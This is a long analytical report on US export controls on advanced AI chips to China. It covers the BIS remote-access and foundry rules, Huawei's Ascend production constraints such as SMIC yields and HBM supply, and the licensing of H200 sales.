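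The small data centre in the top row may be in the most trouble, because BIS's reading applies to chips shipped as early as November 2023. A supplier that sold those 400 chips in 2024 may have reasonably believed it was following the law.

### The five-country licence and the exclusions

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal and may add other countries. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on US security and how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department might use import restrictions or Entity List designations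 against a country that tolerates evasion.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead report the recipient, destination and number of chips each month. This exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can import 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing.

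Another exclusion covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The data centre can provide any amount of computing power for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text or images doesn't qualify. Recommender systems are a huge business for Chinese internet companies, so the exclusion leaves much ordinary commerce unaffected. But the same chips can also train language models, and an operator usually can't tell from outside what a customer's program is doing.

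### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS once told cloud companies that it didn't regulate computing services, and later urged Congress to pass a bill that would give it power over remote access. It then issued the rule even though the bill hadn't become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for some parts of the rule is unclear.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It can argue that it is regulating the use of a chip subject to American export controls, rather than the rental service. That argument seems strong for new shipments. In 2022 BIS required licences for ordinary parts going into Chinese supercomputers, so attaching conditions to a chip's use is not new. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad, whose owners may have bought them without such conditions. The 50 per cent test is the hardest part to defend when BIS applies it to past sales,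 because a company accused of breaking the law in 2024 could quote BIS's earlier advice.

Most foreign operators will probably comply without waiting for a court to decide. Chinese companies rent from them to use American chips, and a data centre needs newer chips every few years. BIS can make those hard to get, and it can put an operator on the Entity List even if the operator has no assets in the United States.

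### Problems of counting and checking

The counting rules leave some important cases unclear, including whether chips rented by separate companies are added together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, they exceed the limit together, but none does alone. Holland & Knight's summary refers to access by "companies", which suggests adding them up, while National Law Review's second article refers to access by "a company". Adding them up would fit the rule's purpose better, since front companies could otherwise share a large cluster.

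A single Chinese company could also rent 757 H100s from each of many unrelated operators, but it would need 43 operators to reach the 32,000 chips in the example training run. Training one model over the internet across 43 sites would be slow, and BIS might treat the sites as linked once they shared the work. Running finished models is much easier to divide, because each site can serve its own users independently. The rule is therefore better at stopping large training runs than at limiting the use of models.

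BIS gets most of the information it needs from the companies it regulates. An operator checks its customers' ownership documents, the supplier collects the results, and BIS sees them if it asks. A Chinese company can rent through a firm in a third country whose documents appear to be in order, much as smugglers buy through front companies. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, warned that colocation operators in particular "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users" of the computing power.

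Still, operators now take a greater risk if they answer falsely, and silence no longer protects the seller. Malaysia also plans to require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. Officials could then compare each site's imports with its power use, but they couldn't tell who was using the chips. To find that out, BIS will need something closer to an audit of customer accounts.

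### The cost to host countries

Malaysia accepted the rule quickly. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply, although his ministry was still asking Washington what compliance meant. The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later Amir said, "We will comply", and predicted that demand for computing would remain strong.

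Investors were less calm, and shares in the Malaysian data-centre contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported. The bank CIMB thought Malaysia had more to lose than any other country in Southeast Asia. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of current construction would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That would be a modest loss for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

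An American company building in Johor can avoid the five-country licence, while a Malaysian company next door has to apply and wait. Washington may have good reasons to trust American operators more, since it can question or prosecute them directly. But the difference also gives them a commercial advantage, which host governments that want their own cloud industry will probably notice.

### Beijing's response and the pull of Chinese chips

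On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Both ministries said it broke understandings between the two countries. The two presidents were due to meet within days, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

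Critics in both countries attributed the rule's timing to domestic politics. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy over Jensen Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, blamed political pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Domestic politics may explain why the rule came in November, but the House vote in January shows that the idea predated the scandal.

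The rule could also reduce US leverage. While Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad, they kept writing software for Nvidia hardware, their rental fees supported Nvidia's sales, and Washington could threaten to cut them off. Once they are cut off, they have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's processors and to help fund Huawei's next generation. Supporters of the rule can answer that Beijing was already trying to replace American chips, and that unrestricted access to the best Nvidia hardware in Johor made the embargo largely pointless.

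Foreign data centres can't easily switch to Chinese hardware to keep their Chinese customers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US export law, so an operator that installed them could endanger its supply of Nvidia chips. The warning is less of a deterrent inside China, where a developer that loses its rented cluster will buy as many Ascend chips as Huawei can deliver.

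## Huawei's Ascend chips: dies from Taiwan, then production in China

How many Ascend chips Huawei can deliver depends on where it gets the parts. Each chip needs one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the processor's circuits, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC lawfully made the dies for the first Ascend 910 until US rules introduced in 2020 stopped it. TSMC was still making many of the dies after that, although SMIC, China's largest foundry, seemed to have taken over. TSMC says it did not know the dies were for Huawei.

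### The dies TSMC made for another customer

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC inside. TSMC told the US Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

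Estimates of the number of dies range from more than 2 million, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to nearly 3 million, by Lennart Heim of RAND. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. Huawei puts one die in a 910B and two in its successor, the 910C. SemiAnalysis's figures for the 910C imply a TPP of about 6,240 per die, so 2 to 2.9 million dies would have as much computing power as about 790,000 to 1.1 million H100s if they all worked and Huawei found memory for them. By these estimates, one deceived foundry added more to China's supply of computing power than several years of smuggling would at the rate Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024.

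In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips with 7-nanometre (nm) or more advanced designs to Chinese customers. Two months later it added 14 Chinese and two Singaporean organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. These measures did not recover the dies, and TechInsights still found TSMC silicon in the 910C chips it examined in 2025.

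### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry works from a layout file and may know little about the product, and some contracts prevented the foundry from analysing the design. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of any design that combined high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and pay another company to package it into something more powerful.

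BIS therefore based its new rule on facts a foundry can check for itself. The rule presumes that any logic chip of the 16/14 nm grade or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry or packaging company can overcome this presumption if one of the following is true:

- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent in China or another D:5 country, and let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter.
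- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the work and gives the same assurance.

The limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without HBM. BIS calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre, about 91 million for TSMC's 7 nm process. At that density, a single die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. Two dies of 200 square millimetres in one package also exceed the limit, because the rule adds them together. Huawei's die reportedly measures about 665 square millimetres, which works out to about 60 billion transistors, so TSMC would have needed a licence to supply it whatever Sophgo said it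 was for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave chip designers in friendly countries until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. After that date, authorised status would last only 180 days from the application. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, partly to give officials more time to process the applications.

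The remote-access rule of November 2026 made the foundry rule much stricter. According to National Law Review (2026), counting a chip's transistors is generally no longer enough to ship it without a licence if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which advanced chips already needed a licence, or in one of five countries that the same rule added. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries. Their designers must now be approved or authorised, and BIS gives neither status to companies with a Chinese parent. So 7 nm car chips designed by a Shanghai company seem to need a licence even if they are far too slow for AI. Previously, TSMC could have counted the transistors and shipped them.

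A foundry also needs a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither authorised nor approved. Holland & Knight point out that this immediately affects Israel, whose designers can't become authorised and must wait for approval. In South Korea, 이 (2026) reported concern for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. But a shell company in Taiwan with well-hidden owners could still pass as an authorised designer, at least until it has to apply for approval.

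### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

Without dies from Taiwan, Huawei depends on SMIC, which has no EUV machines. The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and the angle over which its lens gathers that light:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k measures how difficult the process is, with 0.25 as the theoretical minimum. For the best DUV machines, with k at 0.28:

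0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Lines can therefore repeat every 80 nm. The closest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart ("7 nm" is a trade name, not a measurement). An EUV machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print them in one exposure.

SMIC has to build up the pattern in steps. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls of film for every line, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm. The factory then etches this pattern into the layer below. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nm. More exposures then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

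With enough steps, this method can also produce 5 nm-class chips. But each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and each step is another chance to ruin the chip. A layer that needs three exposures also takes three times as long on the lithography machine, and the factory needs more deposition and etching machines for the extra steps.

SMIC has used these methods for several years. TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and another in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes SMIC's newest process, N+3, as 7 nm class. TechInsights called it 5 nm class after examining a phone processor, but found it much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The labels differ partly because no official standard defines either class.

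### From wafers to finished chips

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on its most advanced processes was less than a third of TSMC's, and that its prices were 40 to 50 per cent higher. A year later the newspaper put the yield for Huawei's AI chips at close to 40 per cent, up from 20. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes the figure.

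A rough calculation shows why it matters. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 80 whole dies of 665 square millimetres. Assume that SMIC tests every die, that Huawei combines two good ones in each 910C, and that 90 per cent of the finished packages work:

| Yield of dies | Good dies per wafer | Finished chips per wafer | Wafers a month for 600,000 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
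| 20% | 16 | 7.2 | 6,900 |
| 40% | 32 | 14.4 | 3,500 |
| 60% | 48 | 21.6 | 2,300 |
| 80% | 64 | 28.8 | 1,700 |

Huawei must test its dies before packaging them in pairs. If 40 per cent of the dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing, both dies would work in only 16 per cent of packages.

Defects reduce yield most for large dies. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, a 40 per cent yield at this size implies about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 110 square millimetres made on the same wafer would have a yield of about 86 per cent. SMIC's success with phone chips is therefore weak evidence that it can make large AI dies with a good yield.

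Low yields make each chip more expensive, but probably not too expensive to sell. If TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer and SMIC charges $15,000, the silicon for a two-die chip costs about $350 from TSMC at an 80 per cent yield and about $1,000 from SMIC at a 40 per cent yield. Even $1,000 is a small part of the price of an AI chip that sells for many thousands of dollars. Low yields matter more because they reduce the number of usable chips from each wafer.

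Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, from an implied 20,000 or so wafers a month to 100,000. At a yield of 40 per cent, making 600,000 Ascend chips a year would use about a sixth of the 20,000. But Huawei also needs these wafers for its phones. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) cites Huawei's figure of more than 100 million phones and other devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023. If SMIC made all those processors at the size and yield above, they used more than 5,000 wafers a month.

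Huawei also wants to improve its chips without printing finer lines. It claims that "LogicFolding", a new way of arranging circuits, raised the transistor density of the Kirin 9050 by 53.5 per cent. Even if an independent laboratory confirms this figure, Huawei would still have to show that the method works on dies several times larger.

### High-bandwidth memory as a separate limit

More wafers from SMIC do not help if Huawei runs out of HBM. A stack of HBM contains several memory dies joined by thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires foreign suppliers of HBM to have a licence to sell separate stacks to China.

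That rule came out on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. Chinese companies had much more than four weeks' warning. Reuters reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 13 million stacks had reached China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. It also described shipments of HBM loosely soldered to cheap processors so that buyers could remove the memory. The firm expected HBM to become Huawei's main bottleneck once the stockpile ran down.

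Huawei's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that is stacked to make HBM. SemiAnalysis thought CXMT might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs, but Huawei would need 4.8 million to make 600,000. CXMT reportedly gave customers samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, in late 2025, but samples don't show that it can make millions of stacks at a good yield. A single bad die or poor connection can ruin a whole stack.

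The December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left a gap in the controls on memory factories because it defined advanced DRAM by dimensions from an industry roadmap, which didn't match what factories produced. BIS corrected this six weeks later in the foundry rule. It raised the limit on memory cell size from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the density limit, and added to the definition any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, the feature that makes HBM possible. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell equipment to factories that the earlier definition had missed.

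Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use HBM of its own design, without saying who would manufacture it. The first of them, the Ascend 950PR, has slower memory than the 910C. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for recommendation systems and for reading prompts, which need less memory bandwidth than writing answers. Designing a chip for these tasks makes sense when memory is scarce, so the choice suggests that Huawei is short of it.

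### Tools, spare parts and the MATCH Act

Chinese factories bought heavily before each new restriction on equipment. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's system sales in the first half of 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP later calculated that Chinese companies spent $38 billion that year on machines from the five largest foreign toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Much of this buying was legal, because whether a sale is restricted depends on the machine and the factory, and SMIC has many factories making older chips. A DUV machine can help make both older and advanced chips, so a supplier may not know which kind the buyer will make.

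The machines still need parts, software and repairs, so American officials have tried to restrict these too. The December 2024 rule treats a software key like the software or hardware it unlocks, even when the key only renews an existing licence. The foundry rule added controls on parts, software and technology that improve the resolution or alignment of DUV machines, which repeated exposure depends on. BIS also extended its rules to foreign-made tools containing chips produced with American technology, and chipmaking machines contain many such chips. The Netherlands and Japan are exempt, so ASML and Tokyo Electron remain under their own governments' rules.

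China is also replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. Naura and AMEC make etching and deposition machines, and SiCarrier, which has ties to Huawei, is developing a wide range of tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. Lithography machines are harder to replace. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV machine designed for 28 nm chips, which could in principle make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. The machine may still be years from producing chips reliably.

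The most ambitious project is a Chinese EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that filled most of a factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from prototype to commercial production, though the Shenzhen team can learn from ASML's solutions and buy parts from old machines. If the team succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of keeping SMIC behind TSMC.

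Supporters of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2026, want to use that advantage while it lasts. The bill would press allied governments to restrict the sale of important chipmaking machines to China, including DUV machines, and the servicing of machines already there. If those governments refused, the United States would apply its own export law to their companies.

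A servicing ban could reduce SMIC's output much sooner than a ban on new machines, because its factories already have hundreds of foreign machines that need maintenance. But ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose a large market, and the ban would encourage Chinese factories to buy whatever domestic machines they can get. The Dutch and Japanese governments may also cooperate less readily if Congress gives them an ultimatum.

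### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The Ascend figures below are Huawei's announced specifications for the 950PR and SemiAnalysis's estimates for the 910C. The H100 and B300 figures come from Nvidia.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,480 | 8,000 | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Not supported | 2,000 | Not supported | 13,500 |
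| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Software platform | CANN | CANN | CUDA | CUDA |

The 910C has 79 per cent of the H100's TPP. In *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, Hart (2026) puts its performance at 60 to 70 per cent of the H100's when running language models, which suggests that some of its rated speed goes unused. Hart also says that the 910C has a seventh of the B300's speed at 4 bits, but that ratio fits the 950PR, the first Ascend chip to support 4-bit numbers.

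The 950PR has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the older 910C. Counting chips can therefore be misleading, since 750,000 950PRs have less combined TPP than 600,000 910Cs. However, the 950PR supports an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C lacks, and developers increasingly use that format to save memory and time.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it has 1.7 times the computing power of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also draws 3.9 times the electricity, about 560 kilowatts compared with 145, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei's customers have installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" with 910Cs. If each has 384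 chips, together they contain at least 384,000 chips and draw at least 560 megawatts.

Software is harder to compare. Engineers have written AI programs for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for well over a decade. Huawei's alternative is CANN. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Huawei's strongest success is DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD.

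That success was in running a finished model, which is easier to move to another chip than training is. Engineers can adjust the software for one popular model once and use it millions of times. During training, thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one unstable connection can interrupt them all. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems.

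Huawei plans to release faster chips. City News Service reports that the Ascend 960 is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950PR, its TPP will be about the same as that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, double the roughly 300,000 for 2025.

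Forecasts for later years are less direct. The Center for a New American Security averaged several estimates of Huawei's 2026 production and got 390,000 H200-equivalents. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in total computing power. By contrast, the broker Bernstein forecast that China's AI chip supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028.

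| Year | Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips |
| 2025 | MEXC News | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | All Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies |
| 2026 | MEXC News | About 600,000 | 910Cs only |
| 2026 | Tom's Hardware | About 750,000 | Huawei's target for the 950PR |
| 2026 | Center for a New American Security | 390,000 | H200-equivalents |
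| 2027 | McGuire | 2% of Nvidia's output, down from 5% in 2025 | Total computing power |
| 2028 | Bernstein | More than China needs | Chips from all Chinese suppliers |

The 2026 estimates are closer than they seem. By TPP, 750,000 950PRs equal about 380,000 H200s, close to the think tank's average. The 600,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's 2025 report would equal about 470,000 H200s, though Huawei may have since shifted production to the 950PR.

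The estimates for 2025 differ partly because some cover everything Huawei could ship, including dies from Taiwan, and others cover only what SMIC could make. Bloomberg's sources also expected Huawei to produce up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend models in 2026, but this figure includes dies already in stock. Dividing it by two to estimate the number of chips would overstate new production in China and overlook any models with more than two dies.

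Sources may also have reasons to favor high or low estimates. Low estimates help BIS officials defend the controls, while high ones benefit Huawei's suppliers and investors. McGuire opposes selling advanced chips to China, and his case is stronger if Huawei is weak. Still, his percentages could fall even while Huawei's production rises quickly, because Nvidia is growing too and each new generation of its chips is much faster.

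The biggest uncertainty for 2028 is probably whether memory supply can keep up with SMIC's wafers. If SMIC reaches 100,000 wafers a month and gives Huawei a fifth of them for two-die chips at a 40 per cent yield, Huawei would have enough dies for about 3.5 million chips a year. Those chips would need 28 million stacks of HBM, 14 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for CXMT in 2026. A forecast could therefore be far too high if it considers only wafers, or far too low if it assumes CXMT will remain at its 2026 level.

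### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software while they could buy them freely. Now, according to Tom's Hardware, orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others have led Huawei to expect about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Smaller Chinese chip designers benefit too. Hart reports that Biren's revenue grew by nearly 2,000 per cent, from a very low base, to $184 million in the first half of 2026.

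Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report. The sales are weak evidence of which chip customers would choose freely, since Washington restricts Nvidia's sales and Beijing discourages companies from buying its chips. But Huawei can still spend the revenue on better chips and software.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace American chips. Beijing created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic production. Huawei announced the Ascend line in 2018, before the United States put the company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades".

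The same rule also contains evidence for the critics' view, because it describes how China responded to earlier restrictions by funding research, building new factories and supporting domestic toolmakers. Beijing's goal may be decades old, but the controls changed how private companies acted on it. Before the controls, Tencent had little reason to spend engineers' time on Ascend software while better Nvidia chips were available, and SMIC had little reason to risk production on an unproven Chinese machine.

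The controls have probably sped up China's effort to make its own AI chips, but it is less clear whether they have brought self-sufficiency closer. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Ascend, while banning EUV machines and HBM makes Ascend harder to produce. The case for the policy is strongest when both bans are in force, so that Huawei has plenty of orders but can't fill them. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at both China's AI and its chip industry, which fits this reasoning.

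The combination of controls worked badly in the first years. Huawei could fill many of its new customers' orders while SMIC and CXMT improved, because it had dies from TSMC, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and several years' worth of imported machines. Those stocks delay the effect of the controls, so Huawei's sales up to 2026 are a poor guide to how much it can produce once they run out. CXMT's HBM output will be a better guide, because Huawei needs memory for every chip and cannot make up for a shortage with more wafers from SMIC.

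## The H200 sales and the trade truce: controls traded in negotiations

Huawei's memory shortage helps the United States only while Chinese companies can't buy enough American chips instead. Washington can let them buy more by granting export licences, and Beijing can press it to do so by withholding materials that American factories need. Since April 2025 both governments have bargained with their export controls. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies in six months, but Beijing kept most of them out of mainland China.

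### From a ban to a share of the revenue

In April 2025 Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort, where a place cost $1 million. Shortly afterwards the administration shelved a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, but then required a licence for it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *След призив от Тръмп Nvidia върна Дженсън Хуанг начело на компанията*. In July it changed course again and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Officials had restricted the chip on security grounds, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

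In August Trump said he had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 if the government received 15 per cent of the revenue. He had first asked for 20 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications, so lawyers doubted that the government could collect the money. Three months later the administration still had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect.

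This hardly mattered for the H20, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion for the quarter ending in April.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that this time the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20. The administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

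### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January. Sellers still need a licence, but if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The figures for the B30A below are press estimates.

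| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A | 28,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 0.4 per cent under the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits around existing products. A chip has to stay under both limits, so fast memory alone can now disqualify it, which was not true under the 2022 and 2023 tests.

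The rule also caps a seller's exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, measured in aggregate TPP since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send 1 million to China. Designing another chip only for China would be pointless, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero. But the cap is a weak limit on China's share of new computing power, because it is based on an older chip's whole sales history and stays just as high after American customers have moved on to faster chips.

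Applicants must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale has to check samples from every shipment against the specifications in the application. It must do this in the United States before the chips are exported. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring Taiwanese-made chips into the United States before sending them to China.

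That detour allows the government to collect its 25 per cent, which the rule itself does not mention. Trump imposed it separately, as a tariff on eligible chips that companies import into the United States before shipping them to China, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains. An import duty avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, although it affects the seller in much the same way as an export tax would.

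The remaining conditions concern the customer. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it will keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List. The seller must give BIS a list of any remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's approval to give an undisclosed customer the weights of a model trained on them. This condition goes further than most chip controls because it still applies to the model after training.

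BIS would probably struggle to enforce the new rule inside China. It has argued that outsiders can't reliably tell civilian from military users there, yet the rule relies on Chinese companies to do so. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify, but its inspectors can't visit a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent.

The rule also treats a Chinese company's foreign data centres more harshly than its domestic ones. An application to ship H200s to Tencent in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, but one for Tencent's site in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

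### Where the licensed chips went

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The licences covered 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* also reports nearly 900,000. If all were H200s, they would be enough for 27 of the example training runs at once and have more than twice the computing power that the Center for a New American Security expected Huawei to produce in 2026.

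Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). More companies had received American licences by then, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found deliveries negligible. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent entered China in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

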